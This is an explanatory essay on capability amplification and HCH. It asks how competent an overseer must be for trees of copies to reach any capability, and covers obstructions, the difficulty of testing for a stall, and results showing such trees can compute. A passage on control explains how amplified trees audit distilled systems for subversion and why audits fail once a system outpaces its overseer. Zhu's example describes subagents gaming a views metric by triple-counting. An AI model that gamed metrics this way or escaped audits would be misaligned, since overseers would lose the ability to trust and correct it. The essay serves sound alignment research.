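# The universality threshold in capability amplification: how competent must the overseer be?

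## What the threshold claim says and where it comes from

Capability amplification is a proposed method in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The method turns a weak problem-solver, such as a person who can think for only an hour or a day, into a stronger one by having many copies of it work together. The copies split a hard question into easier ones, hand those to further copies and combine their answers.

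Proponents of capability amplification believe that if an individual is competent enough, a large enough tree of copies of that individual can reach any capability. Below that threshold of competence, they think the tree gets stuck at some level, however many copies are added. Nobody has shown where this universality threshold lies, or that a person with one day to think is above it.

### The problem behind amplification

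Training an AI system requires some definition of good behaviour, and the obvious definitions are inadequate for a system that should exceed human ability. *Capability amplification* (Christiano 2019, a copy of an older essay) considers several of them. A system that imitates people will not improve on what they can do, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people will not improve on their judgement. Simple goals, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down, leave out most of what people care about, and writing down everything they care about would be a massive project. People also care about consequences over years or decades, which are of little use as a practical target for machine learning.

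Christiano gets around this by defining an improvement instead of an ideal. He starts with a policy A, meaning any rule that maps inputs to outputs, and looks for a procedure that uses A to produce a better policy, which he writes A⁺. The procedure can be very inefficient. In his set-up, one run of A takes a second, while the procedure can take a whole day and run any number of copies of A. It can also include people who think about the problem themselves or use any other tools they have.

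The main alternative he considers is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from people's behaviour what they want. He thinks this approach still faces hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like amplification anyway. He is not especially optimistic about amplification either. He calls it less tractable than the other problems he has outlined, and better suited to philosophically minded researchers than to machine learning specialists.

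Amplification looks easier than building a good system from nothing, because one starts with a policy only slightly worse than the target and can take far more time than the finished system will have. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts the first advantage in a comment on Christiano's essay. If a slightly weaker policy were enough, he argues, one could solve the whole problem by repeatedly amplifying a neural network with random weights. He grants that the advantage is more powerful when the starting policy is already strong and aligned, such as a human working on short inputs for a short time. This is close to the threshold idea, since it makes success depend on the starting policy.

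### From three easy questions to a tree

In Christiano's example, a question-answering system A answers "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds to spend then tries to get the answer by asking A other questions. The person first asks how to quantify water-solubility, and A says that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The ratio is about 5.6, so the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

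A itself did not change. Both figures were available from the start, but A lacked the step from the original question to the two measurements that settle it. The person supplied that step and did the division at the end. A thousand copies of A, each given only the original question, would all have answered "I don't know."

A consultation tree repeats this pattern at every level. Each worker in the tree is a copy of the same individual, human or model, called the overseer. A worker gets one question and a limited time to answer it, called its lifetime, and ends once it has answered. If the question is too hard to answer directly, the worker splits it into subquestions, passes them to new workers, reads their answers and sends a combined answer upward. The worker with the question about sugar might not remember the figure, and could ask one new worker what table sugar consists of and another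 how much of that compound dissolves in water. No worker has to see the whole problem, but each has to decompose its own question, which means finding subquestions whose answers are enough to answer it, and then combine those answers correctly.

It is less clear how far decomposition extends beyond kitchen chemistry. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which covers Christiano's programme, argues that many tasks can be broken down further than intuition suggests. His example is research on a hard mathematical problem. One worker thinks for a while about possible angles of attack, others try each angle, and every attempt produces a new mathematical problem that is broken down in the same way. Thinking of angles can also be divided into smaller tasks, such as looking at individual features of the problem and checking whether one has solved anything similar. The game of Go, which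 strong players experience as largely intuitive, can be reduced to a very large search through possible moves.

Zhu is less sure about other tasks. Workers can recognise images to the extent that people have clear concepts of the visual features involved. Translation is harder still, because people who translate well have little explicit knowledge of how they do it. Zhu reports that Christiano concedes that translation probably requires relying at some point on a statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y, without breaking it down further. This concession seems important because a tree that relies on unexplained regularities can only use those its workers already know or can learn from data within their lifetimes.

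### HCH, weak and strong

The idealised version of the tree is HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". Zhu defines it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end, and every answer arrives instantly.

Christiano reaches nearly the same object by repeatedly amplifying a policy that initially does nothing. The first round gives whatever a person can do alone with the available tools. The second gives a person who can call on the result of the first, and the third gives a person who can call on the result of the second. Each layer consists of the person plus the layer below, so expanding every layer leaves only the person, repeated a vast number of times. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a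 fixed point that he describes as very similar to HCH. The individual's competence matters so much because the tree can draw only on that person, the tools and the way the copies are arranged.

In weak HCH, workers can only ask questions, answer them and break them down. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and read from and write to a shared external memory. The term "HCH" can be ambiguous in the older literature, since Zhu notes that most people use it for the weak form while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. The difference matters when a task needs a lot of accumulated knowledge. Zhu asks how a person who knows no calculus could design a rocket by consulting copies of themselves. He thinks this sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge would build up in the shared memory and the workers would resemble ants in a colony.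 He is still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

Zhu argues that even weak HCH could do the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the United States. Each worker makes partial progress and passes it to the next, so a chain of workers can emulate one person thinking for a long time. If weak HCH can emulate one such person, it can emulate a team of them, then a team of teams, and eventually any corporation. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which holds only if each worker can write down everything the next one needs. Zhu assumes this without arguing for it.

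Nobody could run such a tree for everyday use, so the proposal alternates amplification with distillation. Distillation trains a fast new system to reproduce what the slow tree does, and amplification then builds the next tree from copies of that system. Zhu compares each round to two steps forward and one step back, because the distilled system is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the tree that supervised its training.

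After the first round the workers are no longer people, and Zhu recommends picturing a corrigible assistant in place of Hugh. A corrigible assistant is honest and cooperative with its operators and open to correction. The first assistant would be a question-answering system whose makers restrict it, for example by limiting how long it can reflect, so that it cannot do anything dangerous without the human overseer noticing. The model that has to meet the competence threshold may therefore be a deliberately restricted one. Christiano recommends studying the human case first, and his example is a person thinking for an hour.

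### The claim in its two halves

The threshold claim is that larger trees can reach any capability if the overseer is above a certain level of competence. Below that level, the tree would stall, meaning it would reach a ceiling that adding workers could not raise.

The clearest early statement of the claim is in Zhu's FAQ. Christiano asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts, and Zhu says he endorsed the final version as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. Zhu's premise is that every difficult or creative insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones. Zhu defines a "universal reasoner" as one that can carry out any computation by reflecting (formally, it can implement any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer). If the first assistant is universal, it should be able to arrive at arbitrarily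 complex ideas by reflecting for long enough. Zhu reports Christiano's opinion that chimps are not universal reasoners and that most humans past some threshold of intelligence are.

The two halves of the claim do not have equal support. Zhu states the upper half outright and gives a reason for it, but he conveys the lower half only through the chimp example. He cites no experiment with chimps or people, and he does not say where among humans the threshold falls or how sharp it is. One could accept that a capable person is universal and still suspect that a less capable person just needs more copies, in which case the effect of competence would be gradual and there would be no sharp threshold.

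Zhu's universal reasoner can reflect for as long as it likes, whereas a worker stops after a day, an hour or ten minutes. The same person might be universal with unlimited time but fall below the threshold with ten minutes, if that is too short to understand what earlier workers have written and add to it. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether humans clear the threshold without specifying how long each worker has.

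For further support, Zhu cites a post called "Of humans and universality thresholds" but gives no author, date or summary. The argument therefore has to be judged as it appears in the FAQ, as an estimate that someone of fairly ordinary ability could prove a famously hard theorem after two billion years of reflection. The term "universality" can also cause confusion, because Christiano later also used it for a different property, namely whether a question-answering system knows everything that a given computation knows.

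### What hangs on it

Christiano's agenda aims for assistants that, however powerful, remain under their operators' control and can compete with systems built without such care. Control depends on auditing. In each round, the tree supervises the distilled system's training, and at random intervals it examines the system's reasoning in full and penalises any sign of subversion very heavily. Zhu expects this to work because the tree is much stronger than the system in training and so can recognise a subversive plan.

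That margin has to hold in every round. If the overseer is below the threshold, the tree eventually stops improving, and no number of copies gives the developers a trustworthy overseer for a stronger system. They can then stop training and keep an assistant that may be weaker than the rivals it has to match, or continue until the tree can't follow the system's reasoning and the audits no longer offer much protection.

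Clearing the threshold would not be enough by itself, because a tree can be capable without being aligned. In Zhu's example, a group of well-meaning agents wants to raise YouTube's revenue and proposes raising its views as a subgoal. A second group, which doesn't know what the subgoal is for, pursues it competently by counting every view three times. Zhu lists whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

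To judge a particular overseer, one first needs a version of the claim that evidence could contradict, including an account of obstructions, Christiano's term for dividing lines that amplification cannot cross. Four checks then follow. The first is whether a tree of workers like that overseer could carry out the required calculations even if every worker performed perfectly. The second is whether errors shrink or grow as the tree gets larger. The third is whether workers who last a day can reach ideas that take years to learn. The fourth is whether workers can still think well enough when each sees very little, since an overseer may be safe only under that restriction. Experiments with people and with language models are easier to interpret after these checks, because a stalled tree and a slow one can look much the same from outside.

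## Stating the claim so that a test could settle it

The claim that a large enough tree can reach any capability leaves unclear which capabilities count, how anyone would recognise that the tree had reached one, and what the workers are allowed to use. Christiano offered a small set of definitions in 2016, when his essay on amplification first appeared. Commenters have found gaps in them, but the definitions make it possible to reason about the threshold.

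### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano starts with a class of policies, 𝒜, that developers could run efficiently. His example is everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. "Any capability" means any capability in this class. A chess player that needs more computation than anyone could supply is outside 𝒜, so a tree that can't match it does not count against the overseer.

To compare policies, he writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they think might arise in practice.

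A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, where A⁺ is the amplified version of A, or if A can reach some policy B in the class 𝒜 that can itself reach C. This gives a chain of policies in 𝒜, where amplifying each one produces something at least as good as the next. The next policy can be worse than the amplified one, which leaves room for the ability that distillation loses in every round.

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the trivial policy that does nothing. The overseer's competence matters because the amplification procedure includes the overseer's own work from the first round on. A less competent overseer would start from the same policy, but every amplification step would give a different result. An overseer is above the threshold if every policy in 𝒜 is reachable from ∅ when that overseer does the amplifying.

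An obstruction divides 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never gives a result as good as anything in 𝓗. Christiano also allows a numerical version, in which amplification cannot raise some score above a certain level.

An overseer is below the threshold exactly when there is an obstruction with ∅ in 𝓛. Suppose first that the overseer is below the threshold, so some policy is unreachable from ∅. Let 𝓛 contain ∅ and everything it can reach, and let 𝓗 contain the rest. If amplifying a member of 𝓛 gave a result as good as some member of 𝓗, that member of 𝓗 would be reachable, so this division is an obstruction. Conversely, suppose there is an obstruction with ∅ in 𝓛. Any chain from ∅ to a policy in 𝓗 would need a link from 𝓛 to 𝓗, and the obstruction rules out every such link, so no policy in 𝓗 is reachable from ∅.

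Christiano writes Ω for the HCH-like limit of repeatedly amplifying ∅. He treats anything Ω can't do as unreachable, so someone looking for a ceiling can ignore distillation and ask whether any number of copies of a person could do the task together. If no way of organising the copies can do it, no amplification procedure can either.

The shortcut is less useful for showing that something is reachable. Every link in a chain has to be a policy in 𝒜, but the layers inside Ω don't have to be. Ω might therefore perform a task that is unreachable in practice because one of the intermediate policies would need a larger network than the developers can run.

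### A ceiling that more workers cannot raise

Christiano gives one example in which an obstruction provably exists. In it, a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and ask for the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, the person can hear at most N bits.

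Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that someone could build using only the values of f on strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 combines it with the person's own contribution, which in N seconds can't reveal any other values of f. The amplified policy is therefore also in 𝓛, so no number of further amplifications will reveal the value of f on a string of N+1 bits.

For example, if N is 3, a worker can report f(101), but the string 1011 takes four seconds to read out. One worker could report f(10) and another f(11), or the workers could together report the value of f on every string of up to three bits. Because f is random, none of these values gives any information about f(1011), so the tree can do no better than a random guess, which will be right half the time.

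Slow reading is only part of the explanation. Suppose the person instead reports whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 still takes too long for one worker, but the tree can now split it. One worker finds that 10 has an odd number of ones, another finds that 11 has an even number, and a third concludes that the whole string has an odd number. Workers with three seconds each can handle strings of any length this way because the answers for the parts determine the answer for the whole, which isn't true of a random function.

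The ceiling rises if each worker lives longer. A worker that lives for four seconds can report f(1011) but gets stuck on five-bit strings. Proponents of the threshold claim expect this pattern from an inadequate overseer, where changing the individual worker helps but changing the number of workers does not.

How much such a ceiling matters depends on what f encodes. If its outputs are random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If they encode what the person values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable. He accepts that a day may be too short to find out what someone values, however clever the questioner is. But a capable system could still know that people don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of it, and that it should not fall behind its competitors. It could learn the details later by interacting with people. Until then, it would have to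 be especially conservative or risk doing terrible things in the short term. He does not consider this catastrophic in the scheme of things.

He worries about the case where f encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions. A policy without f could then lose to a competitor that has it.

The closest real counterpart to this example is probably know-how that people can use only when they see a lot at once, such as an experienced editor's sense that an argument has gone wrong somewhere in a long chapter. This know-how is not random, so at least some of it may break down into explicit steps that short-lived workers could follow. The example proves that such a ceiling can exist, but it doesn't show whether human workers have one.

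### Gaps in the definitions

Chris Leong, in a comment on Christiano's essay, points out that amplifying a worse policy may give a better result than amplifying a better one. This matters for the definitions because a policy can count as reachable even if repeated amplification never produces it. Suppose there are four policies, numbered 0 to 3 from worst to best. Amplifying policy 0 gives policy 2, and amplifying policy 2 gives policy 2, so repetition stops there. But amplifying policy 1 gives policy 3. Policy 1 counts as reachable because it is worse than the amplified version of policy 0, and policy 3 is then reachable through policy 1.

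In this example Ω is policy 2, yet policy 3 is reachable. Christiano's shortcut therefore needs the extra assumption that a better policy always amplifies at least as well as a worse one. This assumption could fail. For example, a system that gives polished final answers may be nicer to use than one that writes out its rough working, but the rough working may be more useful to the next layer.

Leong does not find reachability very useful without a way of choosing which worse policy to amplify, and he doubts that there is a tractable one. Another commenter, Hoagy, adds that the number of candidates is exponential. So a policy can be reachable in Christiano's sense even if nobody has a realistic way to find the route. A test of the claim should therefore specify a particular procedure, including how it picks the next policy.

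Rohin Shah raises a smaller problem with the ordering, which is that some policies cannot be ranked against each other. A good translator and a good accountant, for example, each do better in some situations. Christiano also describes the chain as one in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. Under that wording, a translator could follow an accountant in the chain merely because the translator is not better in every situation. Shah suggests requiring the amplified policy to be at least as good as the next policy in the chain, which fixes the problem and agrees with Christiano's main definition.

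Hoagy objects that "in any situation" is a very strict standard. Under it, a tree that answers ten thousand questions better than another tree but one question worse does not count as better. Hoagy suggests comparing averages over the situations people expect to arise, but admits that this is much weaker.

The strict standard seems unworkable. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano considers calling one set of beliefs better informed than another if it is more accurate about every quantity, but rejects this as totally unachievable. Even learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. Someone who learns that the sky is cloudy will raise their estimate of the chance of rain, which makes the estimate worse if the day is dry. If a tree had to improve on everything, almost every policy would be unreachable for reasons mostly unrelated to the overseer's competence.

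An average over a fixed set of tasks avoids this and can be measured. But a policy that gives excellent answers to 99 questions and a disastrous answer to the hundredth may still have the higher average. The average seems acceptable for judging what the tree can do, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the tree is safe.

Christiano suggests that once researchers find an obstruction, they should ask whether they can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in the upper set, 𝓗. A commenter called rmoehn objects that this looks circular, because sorting policies into 𝓛 and 𝓗 already requires a view about which policies are better. The commenter proposes amplifying until progress stops and letting 𝓗 be whatever is unreachable, without claiming to know what the policies in it look like.

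This repair only moves the difficulty. To say that C is unreachable, one still has to say that no amplified policy is as good as C, and somebody has to make that comparison. *Towards formalizing universality* makes the judge explicit. Let 𝔼 stand for the judge's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of two systems. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² in the judge's eyes if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two systems' beliefs,

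𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The judge always expects the true value to match 𝔼¹'s estimate. If the judge learns that 𝔼¹ estimates X at 10 and 𝔼² estimates it at 20, the judge expects X to be about 10.

Whether a tree passes now depends on who is judging. As Christiano notes, a judge who knows any facts will trust a system in this way only if the system knows those facts too. Two people could therefore both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about the same tree.

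This circularity hardly matters for some tasks. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof whoever runs it, and a computer program passes or fails its tests. The circularity is a serious problem for questions about ethics or long-term policy, where the tree might have to be better than any available judge. It seems sensible to start with tasks whose answers someone can check independently, though success there is weaker evidence about the questions people most want a tree to answer.

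### What has to be fixed first

Even with an agreed way of scoring, the claim "this overseer clears the threshold" is neither true nor false until someone describes the set-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in a critique on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He sees many free variables in Christiano's approach and no consistent way to set them all that makes the whole scheme work.

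One of his examples is how long the workers live. A civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease some of Yudkowsky's doubts about what a tree can achieve. But as he understands the training method, developers need many recorded examples of people at work and couldn't collect enough if each took a month, so the workers get only a day. It would be a mistake to assume long-lived workers when arguing that the tree is capable enough and short-lived ones when arguing that training is practical.

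At least seven things need fixing:

- the worker lifetime, and whether time spent waiting for answers counts towards it
- what the workers know before they start
- the size of the messages they may read and send
- whether they share a memory, and who can change it
- which tools they have, such as calculators or programs they write themselves
- how many workers the tree may use, and how it divides them between questions
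- whether they can look things up, run experiments or talk to people outside the tree.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studies how to break up tasks, considers a human worker with fifteen minutes. If the clock runs while the worker waits for answers, the entire tree has to finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and, whenever answers come back, bring in a new worker who has only the previous worker's notes. The same person might pass one of these three tests of a "fifteen-minute worker" and fail another.

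The number of workers needs a rule as well. In one scheme Ought describes, the top worker receives a budget of calls, decides how much each subquestion may use, and gets the unused part back. A tree could then fail just because a worker near the top gave most of the budget to the wrong subquestion.

Access to the outside world can also mean very different things. Ought treats a Wikipedia search as fairly harmless, because the information changes slowly relative to the time needed to solve the problem. A conversation with a user is harder to handle, because each message changes the situation for every other worker. Web access also complicates testing, because a worker may find the finished answer online.

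Because message size matters so much, William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, recommends evaluating two versions of the proposal separately. In one, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can look at as much of the input as time allows. In the other, the person may see only inputs from a limited set, such as the hundred million two-word phrases that can be made from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. One could then record the person's response to every possible input and replace the person with a lookup table, so anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that the restricted person could. Evidence that people do well with whole pages of text does not show that the restricted version would work.

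Ought also gives an example of how one item on the list can move the threshold. Suppose the task is to sort a list of a million numbers, and workers have to write out in full everything they pass on. A worker who reads one number per second gets through 900 in fifteen minutes, so no one can read the whole question, and adding workers does not help because the first one is already stuck.

Now suppose the workers can pass pointers, which are short labels that stand for a piece of data. The receiver can open a pointer or pass it on unread. The first worker can then give half of the list to one colleague and half to another without looking at the numbers, and they can do the same in turn. Merging two sorted lists also breaks down into small steps, each of which requires someone to compare two numbers. The workers have the same ability and the same amount of time as before, but they can now sort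 the list, although the process is tedious. Whether a person with fifteen minutes is above the threshold for this task can therefore depend on whether they can use pointers.

Once these items are fixed, the claim can take roughly the form of a guarantee that Ought would like to have. For every task and every achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough for the tree to solve the task at that quality. The amount may differ between tasks, so a tree that needs a hundred workers for one problem and a trillion for another can still satisfy the claim. What the claim means depends heavily on how "achievable" is defined, a word Ought puts in quotation marks. Christiano's class 𝒜 offers one definition, under which a quality is achievable if some policy in the class attains it.

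### Missing facts and missing reasoning

A tree can fail because its workers lack a piece of information or because they can't work out what follows from the information they have. The threshold claim is mainly about the second kind of failure. If nobody in the tree knows the melting point of some alloy, and they have no books or laboratory, no amount of reasoning will reliably produce it, even if they are all brilliant metallurgists.

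*Towards formalizing universality* draws the same distinction. Christiano says it would be natural to compare two systems by their empirical information, but he is particularly interested in the different inferences they draw from the same data. The random function is a case of missing facts. A perfect reasoner with every value of f for strings up to N bits would still know nothing about its values for longer strings.

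An experiment can tell the two apart fairly directly. After the tree fails, the experimenter gives the workers every fact that a successful solver used and lets them try again. If they succeed, they were short of information, and the first failure is weak evidence that they are below the threshold. If they still fail, either they could not find and use the facts in the time they had, or they could not reason well enough from them.

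This control is less conclusive when a task requires both knowledge and skill. A calculus textbook contains all the facts one needs about derivatives, but a worker who has never seen calculus may not understand them within a day, and writing a good textbook on relativity would depend on that understanding. So if a worker fails even with the calculus textbook available, the cause could be either its short lifetime or a lack of ability. To distinguish the two, one would have to lengthen the lifetime and see whether the result changed.

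### A stall and slow progress

Yudkowsky describes a case in which extra thinking stops helping. A neural network plays Go, and its moves improve somewhat if it runs for more iterations. An overconfident developer trains a second network to reproduce the state the first reaches after 100 iterations, runs 200 more iterations from that state, and trains a network to reproduce the result. The developer hopes that repeating this will make the player stronger and stronger.

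But the original network is assumed not to get arbitrarily better however long it runs, so each round of training only reaches the same limit sooner. The procedure also has no outside signal, such as who won the game, to show whether the moves are improving. The only guide is the network's own eventual output, if that output ever settles. Yudkowsky contrasts this with AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano offered as a model of amplification. AlphaGo combines a network with a search through possible moves, and a precise training signal at the end of that search keeps it directed at good play.

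The Go network gives a useful definition of a stall. A tree stalls on a set of tasks if its score never exceeds some fixed level below what is achievable, however many workers it has. A stalled tree's score can keep rising forever, as long as the gains shrink fast enough to keep it from passing that level. If progress is only slow, enough workers can reach any achievable score, even if the number needed is absurdly large.

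Christiano agrees that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He does not consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people, including those with only a short time, will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face. He accepts the logic of the example but denies that people resemble the Go network. His reply is also weaker than the previous section's threshold claim, because amplification could produce "good enough" answers and still hit a ceiling before reaching every capability.

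Zhu's FAQ uses Fermat's last theorem as an example of very slow progress. Zhu supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120, three steps down, would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion.

The calculation works only if extra time can make up for lost ability at a finite exchange rate at every step. If amplification stalls at some step, no amount of extra time is enough there, and the multiplication has no answer. Zhu's figures are plausible guesses to varying degrees, but they assume that there is no threshold between 120 and 180, so they can't be evidence that there is none.

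It is hard to settle this by adding workers and plotting the results, as invented scores for two trees show. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved by a tree of n workers. The first tree scores 20 + 10·log₁₀(n), so it gains ten points each time the number of workers grows tenfold, until it reaches 100. The second scores 55 − 35·n^(−0.146), which keeps rising but never reaches 55.

| Workers (n) | Slow progress | Stall | Difference |
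|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 80.0 | 50.3 | 29.7 |

With up to ten workers, the two trees are practically indistinguishable. The difference is obvious with a million, but hiring that many people for each task is impractical. A realistic experiment might stop at a hundred, where the difference is about three points.

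Chance alone easily produces a three-point difference on a small test. An experimenter would need about 1,100 independent tasks for that difference to be roughly twice the standard error, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. Even then, an experiment on a tree that really was stalled would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 2,300 tasks.

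With 100 workers on each of 1,100 tasks, the experiment needs 110,000 work sessions, or 27,500 hours at fifteen minutes each. Larger trees make the difference easier to see but do not reduce the total work. With 1,000 workers per task, about 160 tasks are enough, but that is still about 160,000 sessions. These figures all assume that the experimenter already knows the two exact curves and only has to choose between them. A real experimenter would have to estimate the curves from the same data, and many other shapes would fit.

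Language models make it much easier to run large numbers of sessions, but a curve that still rises at a million workers might level off at a billion. I think more convincing evidence for a stall would be an explanation of what the workers cannot pass on to one another, as in the random-function example, together with data that fit it.

### Why success tells us more than failure

If a tree solves a task under fixed conditions, the task is reachable for that overseer under those conditions. It doesn't matter whether anyone expected the arrangement to work or can explain why it did.

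One still has to check where the solution came from. Yudkowsky worries that workers might succeed only by mechanically operating a program they don't understand. If the experimenter wrote that program, or gave the workers detailed instructions for splitting up the particular problem, much of the credit belongs to the experimenter. The instructions should therefore count as part of the set-up, and a fair test would use the same ones for tasks their author had not seen.

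Failure is harder to interpret because so many arrangements are possible. Someone who tried the sorting task without pointers might have concluded that people with fifteen minutes can't sort long lists, when the problem was how they passed on the data. A failure could also mean that the workers needed a better way of taking notes, or that more of them should have checked each other's answers. Proving a stall requires ruling out every arrangement the rules permit, and an experiment tries only a few.

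For this reason Christiano wants research to produce both a way to reach many policies and an obstruction which implies that no others are reachable. He recommends looking for both at the same time. Each proposed obstruction gives the people designing arrangements something specific to overcome, and if they overcome it, the obstruction was not real. No one has produced such a pair for human workers.

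Successes alone cannot prove the upper half of the claim, because it covers every task in the class. They can make it more plausible, especially on tasks that sceptics expected to be impossible. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggests finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differ and then running the experiment, but he first wants Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expects to fail.

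Proponents should have to be as precise as sceptics. If a sceptic names in advance a task they expect the tree to fail, and the tree solves it, the sceptic's claim is refuted. But if the tree fails, a proponent can always ask for more workers or a different arrangement, unless they said beforehand how many workers and which arrangement they expected to be enough.

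## What a tree of workers can compute in principle

The first check, on computation, is easy to pass. A tree of workers who never make mistakes can carry out any calculation if they can follow simple rules and share a memory. Of the arguments for universality, this one requires the least ability from the workers, so we can learn almost nothing from it about a particular overseer.

### A Turing machine worked by hand

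A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each cell, and a head positioned over one of them. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. At each step, it looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head in a table. The rule gives a symbol to write, a direction to move the head by one cell, and a new state. The machine repeats these steps until it reaches a combination of state and symbol that halts it. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

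Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if its description is on the tape. One table of rules is therefore enough for every computation, and the table can be short. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries.

Workers with a shared memory can run this machine. The memory holds the tape and a note of the current state and head position. Each worker reads the note, looks at one cell, applies one rule and ends. If three neighbouring cells contain 0, 0 and 1, and the machine starts in state A at the first of them, the first three workers do the following:

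| Worker | Note it finds | Symbol in the cell | Symbol it writes | Note it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state A, cell 1 | 0 | 0 | state B, cell 2 |
| 2 | state B, cell 2 | 0 | 1 | state C, cell 3 |
| 3 | state C, cell 3 | 1 | 0 | state E, cell 2 |

The cells now contain 0, 1 and 0, and a fourth worker continues from cell 2. The workers don't need to know what the machine is computing or how long it has been running. Anyone who can match a letter and a digit to a line in a table can do the job in a minute. With enough of these workers and a memory that grows as needed, strong HCH can compute anything computable.

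### Without a shared memory

In weak HCH, the workers can only exchange questions and answers, so their messages have to carry the contents of the tape. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger measured how much this matters using complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

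Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the proof, each worker receives a Turing machine's whole tape in their question. The worker applies one of the machine's rules, copies out the changed tape and asks the next worker what the machine will eventually answer from there. The worker who sees the machine halt reports the result, and the others pass it back up the chain. This works as long as the tape is short enough for one person to read and copy.

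*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) then extended the result to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. EXP contains all of PSPACE, because a machine with limited memory can go through at most exponentially many configurations before it halts or repeats one. Researchers generally believe EXP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

An exponentially long computation can fill a tape that no person could copy. Hubinger's workers therefore ask about only one cell at a time, requesting either the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step *i*, or the symbol *j* cells away from the head after step *i*. These questions stay short even when the computation is enormous. If it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has at most 31 digits.

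Suppose that, in the example above, someone asks for the symbol one cell to the left of the head after step 3. The worker asks for the state and symbol after step 2, and learns that the machine was in state C with a 1 under the head. The rule for that combination moves the head left, so the cell was two places to the left of the old head position. The worker asks what was there after step 2, learns that it was a 0, and answers 0. Each question leads to others about the previous step until they reach step 0, where the tape holds only the original input. To get the final result, the top worker calculates a step number by which the machine must have halted and asks for its state at that point.

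This method uses shorter messages but needs a huge number of workers. If every question goes to a new worker, a computation of only 100 steps takes more than 10³⁰ of them, whereas passing the tape along takes about a hundred. At most 10,201 of those questions are different, so the tree needs far fewer workers if it can store answers and reuse them. The proof shows only that the tree's answer would be right, regardless of how much work it takes to produce.

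| Arrangement | Class reached | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone, or a perfect imitation of one | P | those a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | those a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | every yes-or-no problem that a computer can settle in finite time |

The first row is Hubinger's assumption that a person can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. He also assumes that training has produced a perfect imitation of how the person answers with the tree's help. Real workers make mistakes, which the next check addresses.

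The assumption also gives the person more time when the question is longer, while a worker in a real tree has a fixed lifetime. If a worker can read at most 2,000 characters in its lifetime, weak HCH can't accept a longer question. This is a problem for long inputs, such as a book that someone wants the tree to analyse, but not for large step numbers, since a single line of digits can count more steps than any tree could take. Hubinger's proof for strong HCH avoids the problem by linking each cell to its neighbours with pointers, so a worker can move along a tape of any length while looking at only a small part of it.

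### Language models as workers

A language model has also passed this check. Schuurmans notes that a model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is, by itself, equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. He connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and wrote a short prompt for each of the universal machine's 15 states. One state ignores the symbol it reads, which left 29 cases to check, and the model gave the correct output in all of them. Because it always gave the same output for the same prompt, the 29 checks were enough to prove that the combined system could run any program.

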